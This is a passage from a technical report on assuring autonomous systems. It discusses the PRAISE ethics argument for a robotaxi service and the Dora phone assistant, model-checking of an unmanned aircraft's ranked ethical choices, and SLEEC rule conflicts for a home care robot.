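The workshop report also acknowledges that many of the problems it discusses affect conventional systems, though they become more pressing when a machine makes decisions with little human oversight. The examples here support this, since a gripper that cannot reach its specified force, a formula without units and a monitor that relies on a faulty sensor could all cause trouble in a remotely controlled arm too.

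These examples are less informative about learned components. The report lists machine learning as "not central" to either the debris robot or BERT 2, whose decisions follow rules that engineers can read. Farrell and colleagues could verify a nearly finished system largely because it had separate parts with clear tasks and they were willing to divide one part of the software in two. Engineers cannot easily divide a trained network like SMIRK's detector in the same way.

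## A city robotaxi service: arguing from ethical principles

Proofs and tests can support the claim that a robotaxi stops for pedestrians, but people may have other good reasons to object to it. Wheelchair users may be unable to board, for example, and local taxi drivers may lose their income. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023), in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, propose a template for assurance cases that deal with such objections as well as with safety. They call it PRAISE, for "principles-based ethics assurance", and illustrate it with an imaginary service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide.

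Before PRAISE, Menon and Alexander showed in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* how an assurance case could trace a vehicle's design back to a stated ethical position. They did not prescribe a position, whereas PRAISE also supplies the ethical principles.

The top claim of a PRAISE case is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" to mean that no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. They made the claim about use because people can misuse a well-designed car, and because good use cannot make up for unethical development.

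The definition draws on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that we should judge conduct by principles nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with Kant's demand that people never treat one another merely as means. The word "reasonably" is essential because somebody will object to almost any new service. A taxi company that only wants to protect its monopoly does not have a reasonable objection, because the test assumes people who are looking for an arrangement that others with the same aim could also accept.

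### Benefit, harm and autonomy

PRAISE takes its four main principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect human autonomy, and be just. Each has its own argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The first three arguments each produce a table of effects on the affected groups, and the justice argument then weighs the three tables together.

For the argument on benefit, the team lists everyone who might gain from the robotaxis, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. It then states what kind of benefit each group would receive, how likely the benefit is and how much it would matter to them. The team needs empirical evidence of how likely a benefit is, and may have to ask people how much it matters to them. The operator must monitor the benefits for as long as the service runs. Porter and colleagues quote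 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

The argument on harm follows the same steps, with severity in place of importance, and covers much more than crashes. The taxis might make people anxious, film passers-by or detect some groups badly because the training data included too few of them. The service could also involve exploitation in its supply chain and damage the environment. The claim is only that the service causes no *unjustified* harm, because even driving to the shops exposes other people to some risk.

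The autonomy argument mainly concerns people close to the taxis, and has five conditions:

- The service does not unduly nudge or coerce people.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to facts that they would consider relevant. A lone passenger at night, for example, might not want the taxi to collect a drunken stag party.
- They can give or refuse informed consent. Where this is not feasible, a trustworthy regulator may consent for them.
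- They can stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions. If it would be unsafe for a passenger to take over, the taxi should first stop by itself.

Porter and colleagues describe the three tables but don't fill them in. In the combined table below, the possible entries in plain type come from their discussion, and those in italics are illustrative additions. How much of each risk would remain depends on the precautions the operator takes.

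| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | The taxi may collect strangers they would not choose to travel with |
| Pedestrians | Safer vehicles, cleaner air | Injury, being filmed, poorer detection of some groups | *They cannot opt out of meeting the taxis* |
| Disabled users | *Door-to-door travel without having to drive* | Missing out on the convenience if the taxis are not accessible enough | *Some may be unable to reach the stop button* |
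| Taxi drivers | Retraining or another job, as compensation | Loss of work | *They may have no say in the launch* |

### Evidence for one entry

Suppose the operator claims that wheelchair users will benefit from door-to-door travel. It could support this claim with trip records showing that wheelchair users booked, boarded and arrived without help, and with interviews about how much the service matters to them.

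Two kinds of defeater could undermine the claim. If the booking records showed that the service often cancelled trips for wheelchair users, they would be direct evidence that the claim is false. If every test passenger had brought a companion who unfolded the ramp, the successful trips would provide little evidence about people travelling alone. The operator could answer the second defeater with new trials, but the first would require a change to the service.

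Some questions would remain even with perfect data. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the launch the wait for a taxi falls from 40 minutes to 25 for wheelchair users and from 10 minutes to 5 for other passengers. Both groups are better off, and the gap between them has shrunk from 30 minutes to 20, but wheelchair users now wait five times as long as other passengers, up from four times.

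PRAISE requires that a service does not entrench existing inequalities. To decide whether this service meets that requirement, the participants have to judge whether the gap or the ratio matters more. They also have to judge how much more other passengers should pay so that the operator can buy more taxis with ramps. Further measurements cannot settle either question, so the participants have to give reasons for their judgements.

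### Weighing the distribution

Menon and Alexander point out that autonomous vehicles may reduce overall harm while shifting risk from one group to another. If a city's annual road deaths fell from 20 to 12, for instance, but pedestrian deaths rose from 5 to 7, the total would hide a serious objection to the service. The justice argument is meant to identify such objections, and it has three steps.

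The team first looks for unacceptable combinations of roles: a group that bears only risk, a group that bears risk for minimal benefit without compensation, or people at risk whose autonomy is unduly constrained. A service that put taxi drivers out of work and gave them nothing would fail this test. If the team cannot remove such a combination by changing the vehicle, the service or the surroundings, Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable. Large savings for passengers therefore cannot simply outweigh the drivers' loss, as they could in a calculation of total costs and benefits. However, the rule is less strict than it sounds because the pattern does not specify how much compensation is enough.

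The second step concerns existing inequalities. Besides disabled users, Porter and colleagues mention low-income residents, who might have to travel further to find affordable transport once the robotaxis arrive.

The last step is reflective equilibrium, a procedure adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants compare their intuitive judgements about particular concerns with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts. They propose changes until everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise. In the robotaxi example, the council might publish air-quality data and agree to reconsider the service if the air falls below an agreed standard. The developer and the operator might guarantee passengers' privacy, and the taxi drivers might receive retraining.

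Transparency supports all four arguments. Porter and colleagues want information about the machine and about the decisions people made in developing it. If the taxis repeatedly failed to give way in certain places, for example, investigators might need to know which training data the developers had changed and why. The information should be true, relevant, clear and of the right amount. These standards come from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. Transparency can also do harm, so it is not one of the main principles. A developer can bury an important fact in excessive detail, and somebody can use information about passengers against them.

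### Who takes part

Porter and colleagues intend PRAISE to structure human deliberation, and they insist that it is neither an algorithm nor a checklist. They do not claim that their principles guarantee ethical results or that other approaches could not work as well.

Engineers, developers or operators could use the template to make a case, and regulators could use it to review one. The final discussion should include specialists from several disciplines and the affected groups or their trusted representatives, with adequate representation of the most vulnerable. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should keep the participants focused on reaching a result they could justify to everyone affected. Porter and colleagues consider holding participants to this shared aim more practicable than Rawls's approach of having them imagine that they don't know their own place in society.

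The template divides up the principles in advance, although participants may revise the division. Other approaches give affected people more influence over the structure of the argument from the start. *Fair by design* (2024) describes an open-source tool, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, that developers and affected people can use to build a case about a property such as fairness.

### A trial with a telephone assistant

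The published trial of PRAISE applied it to a medical telephone service, not a vehicle. Dora, made by the British company Ufonia, calls patients for routine consultations, such as the check after a cataract operation, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. At the time of the trial, 12 National Health Service trusts had commissioned it. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied the pattern to Dora in four workshops, described in *Ethics in conversation*.

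Good evidence supported some of the benefits. In a review of real calls, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. The benefits to clinicians were less certain. Dora could free them from repetitive calls, but it could also leave them with only the difficult cases, making burnout more likely. Trainees might lose a chance to practise. Individual clinicians had little say in whether their hospital used Dora, yet might take the blame if something went wrong. The developer had examined the risks to patients much more thoroughly than these risks to clinicians.

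Some patients were also at a disadvantage, including those whose first language was not English or who were uncomfortable on the telephone. The team suggested offering patients a call from a human instead, giving them a number to ring with concerns, and clarifying who was responsible for mistakes. They also noted that patients who could not use Dora might still benefit, because clinicians would have more time. At one site, the average wait for a cataract follow-up had been six weeks, and the target after Dora's introduction was three to four.

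The trial is reasonable evidence that a team can use PRAISE and that the method draws attention to neglected groups, but weaker evidence that the resulting judgement would be fair. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia and three for York, where the pattern originated. Workshops with patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators had not yet taken place. Kaas and colleagues also did not compare PRAISE with another method, so a well-run consultation without it might have found the same problems.

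On justice, they found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, provided that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue". But they had not decided what "undue" meant in a health service where both groups already have limited choice. A robotaxi team would face the same difficulty with pedestrians, who have never been able to choose which cars drive past them.

### Objections to the pattern

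Finding people to speak for the affected groups would be harder in a city than in a hospital. A drivers' association might represent taxi owners but not people who rent their taxis by the week, and pedestrians have no obvious representative. Porter and colleagues do not specify who should choose the representatives. Consent is also difficult. Menon and Alexander note that informed consent requires an accurate understanding of the risk, and suggest that the people most inclined to think autonomous vehicles are safe may also bear more of the risk, because they have less economic power.

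PRAISE records effects by group, which can also hide harm to individuals. A benefit to pedestrians in general might conceal a danger to blind pedestrians, whereas Scanlon's theory gives weight to each person's objection. The team can divide the groups further, as the Dora team did with patients, but it first has to know which divisions matter. It must also decide how widely to look for affected people. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should include the miners who supply the raw materials, the workers who label training images and future generations. They leave this open, but warn that a narrow scope could become "wilful myopia".

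A deeper objection is that the question of what is "reasonable" may have no definite answer. Suppose the operator offers six months of paid retraining to each taxi driver who loses work, and two participants disagree about whether a driver could reasonably demand a year. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that there is no common scale for comparing different benefits, let alone for comparing benefits with risks or limits on autonomy.

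Both sides may also have reasonable objections. A taxi driver may object strongly to the launch, while a blind resident with no other way to get to work may object just as strongly to a ban. Contractualists usually say that participants should compare the strongest objection to each option. PRAISE defines acceptability only in terms of objections to deployment and has no separate goal for comparing the robotaxis with alternatives, such as a better bus service. Participants could raise alternatives in the final discussion, but requiring the comparison would be safer.

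In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) is more doubtful about his own theory than he used to be. He still finds it appealing to base morality on what people can justify to one another, but writes that developing a specific moral theory from this idea "may well" have been a mistake. This does not refute PRAISE, which needs only a workable test for deployment, not a complete theory of right and wrong. The test can still exclude clear cases, such as a service that endangers pedestrians and gives them nothing. But in close cases, it would be a mistake to treat the participants' conclusion as proved by the theory.

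The vague terms also make it easier for a developer to argue for approval. A company that needs a licence has an incentive to find every risk "tolerable" and every constraint justified. Confirmation bias affects ordinary safety cases too, but a stopping distance is less open to interpretation than an "undue" nudge. Porter and colleagues recognise that the discussion could become a "forum to prioritise dominant interests", so they want vulnerable groups and an independent person to take part. These safeguards would be weak if the company chose and paid the participants. A regulator could appoint them instead, and could ask for a record of the objections the group rejected.

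Luke Munn argues more broadly that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE explains its contested terms, provides a place for trade-offs and can include detailed work on training data. This is a fair answer to the first two charges, except that the trial left "undue" undefined. Their answer to the third is that they expect regulators to use ethical frameworks more, so it depends on whether regulators do.

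### What a certificate would cover

To certify a robotaxi service as ethical, a regulator would first have to decide what the certificate covers. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes basing certification on another kind of ethics assurance case, whose main claim is that an AI model meets defined ethical requirements, including principles relevant to where the system operates. But how long a wheelchair user waits depends on how many taxis have ramps and where the operator sends them, which examining the driving software would not reveal.

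Dora illustrates the same problem. It already had a UK conformity mark as a Class 1 medical device, but many of the difficulties Kaas and colleagues found came from how hospitals used it and divided responsibility.

A certificate could instead cover the process, confirming that the operator had consulted the right people, recorded their objections and answered them. An inspector could check this fairly easily, but a careful process can still end in an unfair decision. The claim in PRAISE is about use in a particular context, so a certificate based on it would have to name the city, the service and the conditions, and would need review if any of these changed. For example, if the operator halved the number of taxis with ramps, the old certificate would no longer be justified, even if the software stayed the same.

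Porter and colleagues do not offer such a certificate. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page provides a guidance brochure and suggests that the pattern could become a "gold standard" for ethics assurance, but its example of PRAISE in practice is still the Dora trial.

### Joining ethics to engineering

In March 2025 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) announced a larger structure that includes PRAISE. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls it "balanced, integrated and grounded". It has an ethical argument based on PRAISE at the top, one or more arguments about the safety of whole systems below that, and arguments about the AI models in those systems at the bottom. The argument about a model built for one purpose uses AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case. A separate argument covers general-purpose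 models, such as large language models.

The links matter because a technical result can change an ethical judgement. A performance report might treat SMIRK's high miss rate for the construction worker as a minor weakness. If a robotaxi had the same fault, engineers could use the BIG Argument to trace it up to the claim that risks are fairly distributed, and road workers would have a strong objection to that claim. In the other direction, the fairness claim would give engineers a reason to set a separate detection limit for each important group.

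Safety also depends on some of the other principles. Habli and colleagues point out that human oversight is a weaker safeguard if people lack the freedom to overrule a system, which may reduce confidence in the whole safety case. Some principles can also conflict. For example, more transparency can mean less privacy. The structure makes such conflicts visible but does not resolve them.

Habli and colleagues mainly describe how the arguments fit together, using examples from several fields, including a satellite that looks for wildfires. Because emergency services could miss a fire, engineers required the satellite to identify 95% of the active fires it photographs. They set the limit on false alarms by comparing it with an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. These examples show more clearly how a hazard becomes a requirement than how a principle such as justice does.

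The general-purpose part is also at an early stage. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) build on the BIG Argument and note that general-purpose models can be too complex for established, context-specific methods to handle. This may affect robotaxis too, because developers are working on using language models and vision-language models in self-driving vehicles.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that people adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Adding ethics to a safety case does not remove this weakness. They also point out that few methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. A robotaxi team might agree that wheelchair users deserve fair access, but its engineers would still need to know how many ramps to fit and how long a wait to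 allow.

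## An unmanned aircraft: proving that it picks the least bad option

Ranking ethical principles is one way to make them precise enough for a machine to follow. An unmanned aircraft in an emergency can then compare its options by the principles each would violate. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) showed that a computer can prove that the aircraft's decision-making program follows such a ranking. They work through several emergencies in an earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

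The program, called an agent, makes the high-level decisions, while conventional software flies the aircraft. The agent explicitly stores its beliefs, goals and plans. A "belief" here is a stored statement, such as "the brakes have failed", and it can be false. In ordinary flight the agent uses plans that its programmers wrote and verified against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules of aviation. The ranking matters only when no such plan applies, or when one the agent has tried isn't working. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

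### One emergency landing

In one example, a low-fuel warning makes the agent look for a place to land, and it finds no safe site. The ranking, from most to least serious, is: colliding with people (5), damaging critical infrastructure (4), colliding with objects on the ground (3), breaking the 500-foot low-flying rule (2) and damaging the aircraft itself (1). The planner offers three plans, and the agent compares their worst violations first:

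| Plan | Ranks of the violations | Worst | Next worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | Loses the second comparison |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 | 5 | 2 | Loses the first comparison |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 | 4 | 2 | Chosen |

The power lines and the road tie at 4, so the agent compares their remaining violations and prefers the road. If two plans had all the same ranks, the agent would treat them as equally ethical.

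Adding up the ranks would give a different order. The field with people would score 7 and the power lines 10, so if the road were not an option, an agent that minimised the total would land among people. Under the ranking, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one. This protects people, but the agent checks only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or severe the violation would be. A tiny chance of hitting one person would therefore outweigh certain damage to a power line that supplies a hospital.

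### What the model checker proves

Dennis and colleagues checked the agent with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). AJPF runs the agent's own program, whereas PRISM, the model checker in the BERT 2 study, works on a model that engineers write separately. As it runs the program, AJPF explores every way that events outside the program could turn out.

They applied it to a different emergency, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

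- turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (φ₁, rank 2);
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4);
- make an emergency landing, which risks that collision, risks hitting objects on the ground (φ₃, rank 3) and breaks the 500-foot rule (φ₂, rank 2).

In the model checker's version of this emergency, the intruder can appear or disappear at any point. After a left turn, for example, AJPF explores one branch in which the intruder has gone and another in which the agent has to choose again. It continues until no unexplored situation remains. One of the four formulas it proved is:

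□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

The symbol □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan would violate φ₃, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried would violate φ₃ or φ₄. The other three formulas are similar statements about φ₁, φ₂ and φ₄. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

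These four formulas do not quite guarantee the best choice, because they do not cover ties. If the left turn fails, both remaining plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Returning to base is better because it violates nothing else, but the formulas would also hold for an agent that chose the emergency landing. Dennis and colleagues note that further, similar formulas can show that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

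They also left open how well the method would scale. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes two broader checks. For the fuel emergency, the team added an empty field to the list and checked every combination of available plans. This confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

The other check was on a robot that steers people away from danger. The researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code of ethics. These laws put human safety above obedience, and obedience above the robot's own survival. The model checker tried every possible result of comparing two or three tasks under these laws. It proved that the robot breaks the law on its own survival only if every alternative breaks a higher law. This is stronger evidence about the ranking mechanism because it does not depend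 on a few plans written in advance.

### What the proof assumes

The 2016 article claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Engineers need other evidence that the ranking is right, the labels are correct, the beliefs are true and the planner has not overlooked a better plan.

People choose the ranking, and they can make mistakes in choosing it or in copying it. In their general list of concerns, Dennis and colleagues treat damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but their landing example reverses this order. They intend the ranks to depend on the phase of flight, but somebody still has to justify the reversal.

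In another example, the brakes fail before take-off. The text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed program reverses the ranking, apparently by mistake. As printed, the program would send the aircraft straight on towards a manned aircraft instead of left over the runway lights. According to the paper, the agent did turn left, so the error is probably only in the printed version. A model checker would catch such an error if engineers wrote the formulas from the intended ranking, but not if they copied the order from the program.

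The choice of labels can also change which plan the agent picks. In the conference paper, landing among power lines has four labels and landing on the road has two. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 account uses a shorter list of concerns and gives both plans only the label of property damage, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the road. In the original study, the researchers wrote the plans and labels for each emergency by hand, which avoided the difficulty of producing labels.

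False beliefs are just as serious. If a camera misses the people in a field, as SMIRK sometimes missed its construction worker, the planner may label the field as empty. Every formula would still hold, but the aircraft would land among the people.

Asking affected people to approve the ranking helps, but Dennis and Fisher use an example to show that it isn't enough. They were developing a smart-home program that followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In a fire at night, the occupants needed the lights to see their way out. The program ruled out the evacuation because turning on the lights was a slightly bad means to a very good end.

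Many people could have approved those rules without noticing the problem. Checking the rules against a fire scenario exposes it, because the house should obviously always evacuate in a fire. Dennis and Fisher compare checking rules against such scenarios to validation, and proving that a program follows its ranking to verification. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes another form of validation, an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers match an ethicist's.

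### Certification in three layers

Emergencies are only part of what an aviation regulator has to assess. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and checking each separately:

| Layer | In an unmanned aircraft | What a regulator would check |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | The autopilot responds to wind, speed and height | Whether it flies as competently as a human pilot in a wide range of realistic scenarios |
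| Rules | The agent follows the Rules of the Air | Whether its decisions comply with the rules in normal situations, by proof or by tests |
| Principles | The agent deals with situations that the rules do not cover, or in which it should break them | Whether it applies the right priorities, by proof if they are explicit and otherwise by test scenarios |

They suggest deciding what to check by starting with what examiners test in human pilots, then adding what examiners take for granted. For example, no rule tells pilots to notice that a wing has come off, but engineers have to design software to recognise this. Regulators would also have to specify how much work a system must do, because an automated air traffic controller could otherwise prevent every collision by grounding all the aircraft.

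The principles layer is the hardest to certify. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by passing through a geofence, a digital boundary it must not normally cross, into an unpopulated area. Fisher and colleagues think it should tell air traffic control and cross the boundary. A regulator can check for this behaviour, but someone must first decide when breaking a rule is acceptable, and the law may not allow the aircraft to break it. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even to save a life. They describe the 2016 aircraft study as an initial attempt at verifying this layer, and knew of no proposals for testing it.

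### Self-certifying systems

A certificate can go out of date as parts wear out and surroundings change. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a system should monitor whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. If it was leaving those limits, or about to, it would act to stop the problem getting worse, but it would not renew its own certificate.

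The agent would use four models. A safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original safety case, and a self model describes the system's parts and what they can currently do. A task model lists the work to be done, and an interaction model covers communication with people. In their example, an unmanned aircraft must send its flight status to the operator at least once a second:

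□♦≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

Here ♦≤1 means "within one second". The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive:

working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user))

If sensors report damage to the antenna, the agent records that it is not working. A runtime monitor then infers that the aircraft cannot send, and warns the agent that it has violated the requirement. This inference is too strong, because the definition implies only that the aircraft cannot do both. Fisher and colleagues allow for this in the next step, when the agent checks whether the antenna can still send. If it can't, the agent looks for another way to continue safely and, as a last resort, makes an emergency landing.

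The proposal would work better for some faults than others. An agent can easily notice that a sensor has slowed from 20 readings a second to 10, but it is harder for it to detect a sensor that delivers wrong readings on time. Engineers would at first have to write the monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents. The monitors would also miss any hazard that the original safety case missed. Fisher and colleagues had not yet built such a system.

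### Uncertainty and learned components

The aircraft agent ignored how likely and how severe a violation would be. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) proposed a design that could take both into account. Separate programs would each assess one kind of effect, such as a risk to safety or privacy, and pass their evidence to an "ethical arbiter", which would make the decision. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. The evidence would be difficult to produce, since a simulator can predict collisions but not whether a plan threatens somebody's free will. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the design solves none of these problems. Researchers are still working on uncertainty and risk in ethical decisions, for instance in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) and *A Fuzzy Approach*.

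The usual advice is to keep learned components out of the final decision. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving executive decisions to explicit, symbolic programs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends agents of this type and the same model checker, which runs before operation and so does not slow the agent down. Learned components can supply the agent's beliefs, but they need evidence of their own. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that, for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables, engineers verified both the neural networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the complete control system.

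Proof is much harder if a system learns its ethics from data. Dennis and Fisher think that formally verifying such a system may be beyond current capabilities, although engineers can still test it. They suggest that a system could learn its users' values but store them explicitly, as a ranking or as rules (perhaps with exceptions, like those for the care robot in the next section). It could then recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever the values changed, and report any conflict. For example, if a smart home had learned to rank saving electricity above evacuating at night, it could detect the conflict by checking a fire scenario, before any real fire occurred.

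## A home care robot: turning ethical principles into rules that can be checked

ALMI is a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home. It helps its user cook pasta by fetching ingredients and giving reminders, and it calls emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or there is a fire. Its designers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

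In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use ALMI to illustrate a five-stage process for turning broad principles into rules. Engineers first list what the robot can sense and do. They then write rules with lawyers, ethicists, users and others, check the rules for faults, build them into the robot, and verify that its design obeys them. Researchers call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. The unmanned aircraft used its ranking only when it had no ordinary plans left, but SLEEC rules also cover everyday matters, such as whether to interrupt somebody for lunch.

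### From autonomy to a sensor reading

The list of capabilities contains events and measures. An event happens at a particular moment, like a smoke alarm or an emergency call. A measure is information the robot can look up when needed, such as whether the user is busy. Drawing up this list already raises ethical questions. A camera that detects falls can also invade privacy, and a robot that can tell when someone is ill needs a way to get help. Ethical guidelines also led researchers to add the measure `humanAssents`, which records whether the user agrees to a call after a fall.

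This measure comes from the principle of autonomy. No sensor can detect autonomy, so the stakeholders look for a more concrete proxy, in this case the user's assent. ALMI's voice recognition can pick up the user's answer and set `humanAssents` to true or false, and a rule can then refer to that value.

Turning an ethical principle into a checkable rule loses part of the principle's meaning. Some of ALMI's users may be confused and say yes without understanding the question. A true-or-false value also cannot record that a user would rather have the robot phone their daughter.

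Three of the resulting rules are:

| Rule | Trigger | Required response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | The robot detects a person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, make no call for 4 minutes |

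### What "unless" means

In the SLEEC language, exceptions begin with the word "unless", which is easy to misread. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. She might still attend from Rome by joining remotely, so the paper translates "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ (if ψ is false, then φ), which leaves open what happens when ψ is true. The longer form "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" adds a second condition, ψ → χ.

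This is why R3 needs an explicit ban. If the rule ended with "unless the user does not assent", the robot would have no duty to call, but it would still be allowed to call against the user's wishes.

Rules with several exceptions are harder to get right. One well-known example is a care robot's rule for opening curtains, in which each exception specifies what the robot must do. The robot must open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it must refuse and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it must open them.

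*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule that a dressing robot must call support within a minute of a fall, unless the user does not assent, unless there is an emergency. The researchers evidently meant that the robot should call in an emergency with or without assent. But in the SLEEC language, the last exception that applies takes precedence, and an exception without a response cancels the rule. The emergency exception has no response, so the rule as printed requires no call in an emergency, even if the user has agreed to one. The researchers' tool confirmed that the robot's design obeyed this rule, but that is no evidence that the robot would call for help in an emergency.

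### A refusal and a smoke alarm

Suppose ALMI's user falls while cooking and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm then sounds. R2 requires a call and R3 forbids it. Whether the robot can obey both depends on the timing. Let the ban last P minutes from the fall, let the deadline for answering an alarm be D minutes, and let the alarm sound t minutes after the fall. The robot must call by t + D at the latest, and the ban includes its own last moment, P. Obeying both rules is therefore impossible when

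t + D ≤ P, or in other words t ≤ P − D

Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules gives P, the length of the ban, as 4 minutes, so with D = 2 the rules conflict if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. Their text gives P as 3 minutes, which reduces this to the first minute. They also describe a conflict for any alarm within three minutes of the fall, but this is too broad, because if the alarm sounds after two and a half minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call on time. With the four-minute ban, it would have to wait a minute and a half in a kitchen that may be on fire, so the outcome can be unsatisfactory even when the robot obeys both rules.

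Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. P − D is then −1, so no alarm that sounds after the fall can cause a conflict. If the alarm sounds a minute or more before the fall and the robot has not yet responded, the ban covers all the time the robot has left to respond. This is the only remaining conflict under the definition in Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, and a robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm will avoid it.

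The shorter ban also weakens the person's refusal, because after one minute no rule prevents the robot from calling support against their wishes. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it is a moral choice that a consistency check cannot justify, since removing the right to refuse altogether would pass the same check. The ban could be longer than one minute, because any ban under two minutes prevents a conflict with a later alarm.

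The SLEEC language also requires every prohibition to have a time limit, so the stakeholders cannot write a ban that lasts until the person changes their mind. They could keep the four-minute ban and add an exception for smoke. This seems a better repair, because the refusal would still hold after an ordinary fall. The exception would need a new measure of whether the alarm is sounding, since exceptions can refer only to measures.

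### A person who cannot answer

R3's second fault is that it treats silence as a refusal. An unconscious person cannot assent, so `humanAssents` is false and the robot must not call for four minutes, even though help may be most urgent then. R3 does not require a call even after the ban ends.

The repaired rule, R3′, applies the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs another measure, `userResponsive`. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned component to check for a response. If no such component is reliable enough, the rule cannot be repaired this way.

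This repair depends heavily on the sensor. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for the user's answer, it will again delay help for an unconscious person. R3′ also still treats any answer other than yes as a refusal. An answer of "I don't know" triggers the ban, and the rule does not require the robot to ask again.

### Checking rules in pairs and as a whole

Calinescu and colleagues find the two faults with different methods. They find the conflict by checking pairs of rules in tock-CSP, a formal language for describing processes, in which an event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process that allows only the sequences of events the rule permits. A model checker called FDR then runs the processes for two rules side by side and looks for a point where no event can happen or only time can pass.

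In one of their examples, a firefighting drone must fly home within a minute of a low-battery warning if the air is cool, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. FDR found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the warning, the drone can't obey both rules when the minute runs out 47 seconds later.

The second fault comes from LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that translates the whole set of rules into logic and checks them together. If L(R) is the set of all histories that obey every rule in R, Feng and colleagues can define the main faults precisely:

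| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | An acceptable history so far triggers a rule, but has no continuation in L(R) | The user refuses a call, and then the smoke alarm sounds |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule leaves L(R) unchanged | Two rules together already guarantee what a third demands |
| Insufficiency | L(R) contains a history with a listed harm | The robot never calls for somebody who answers "I don't know" |
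| Over-restriction | L(R) contains no history that achieves a listed purpose | The robot should stay with a fallen person for 30 minutes, but must call support within 10 and leave within 15 minutes of the call |

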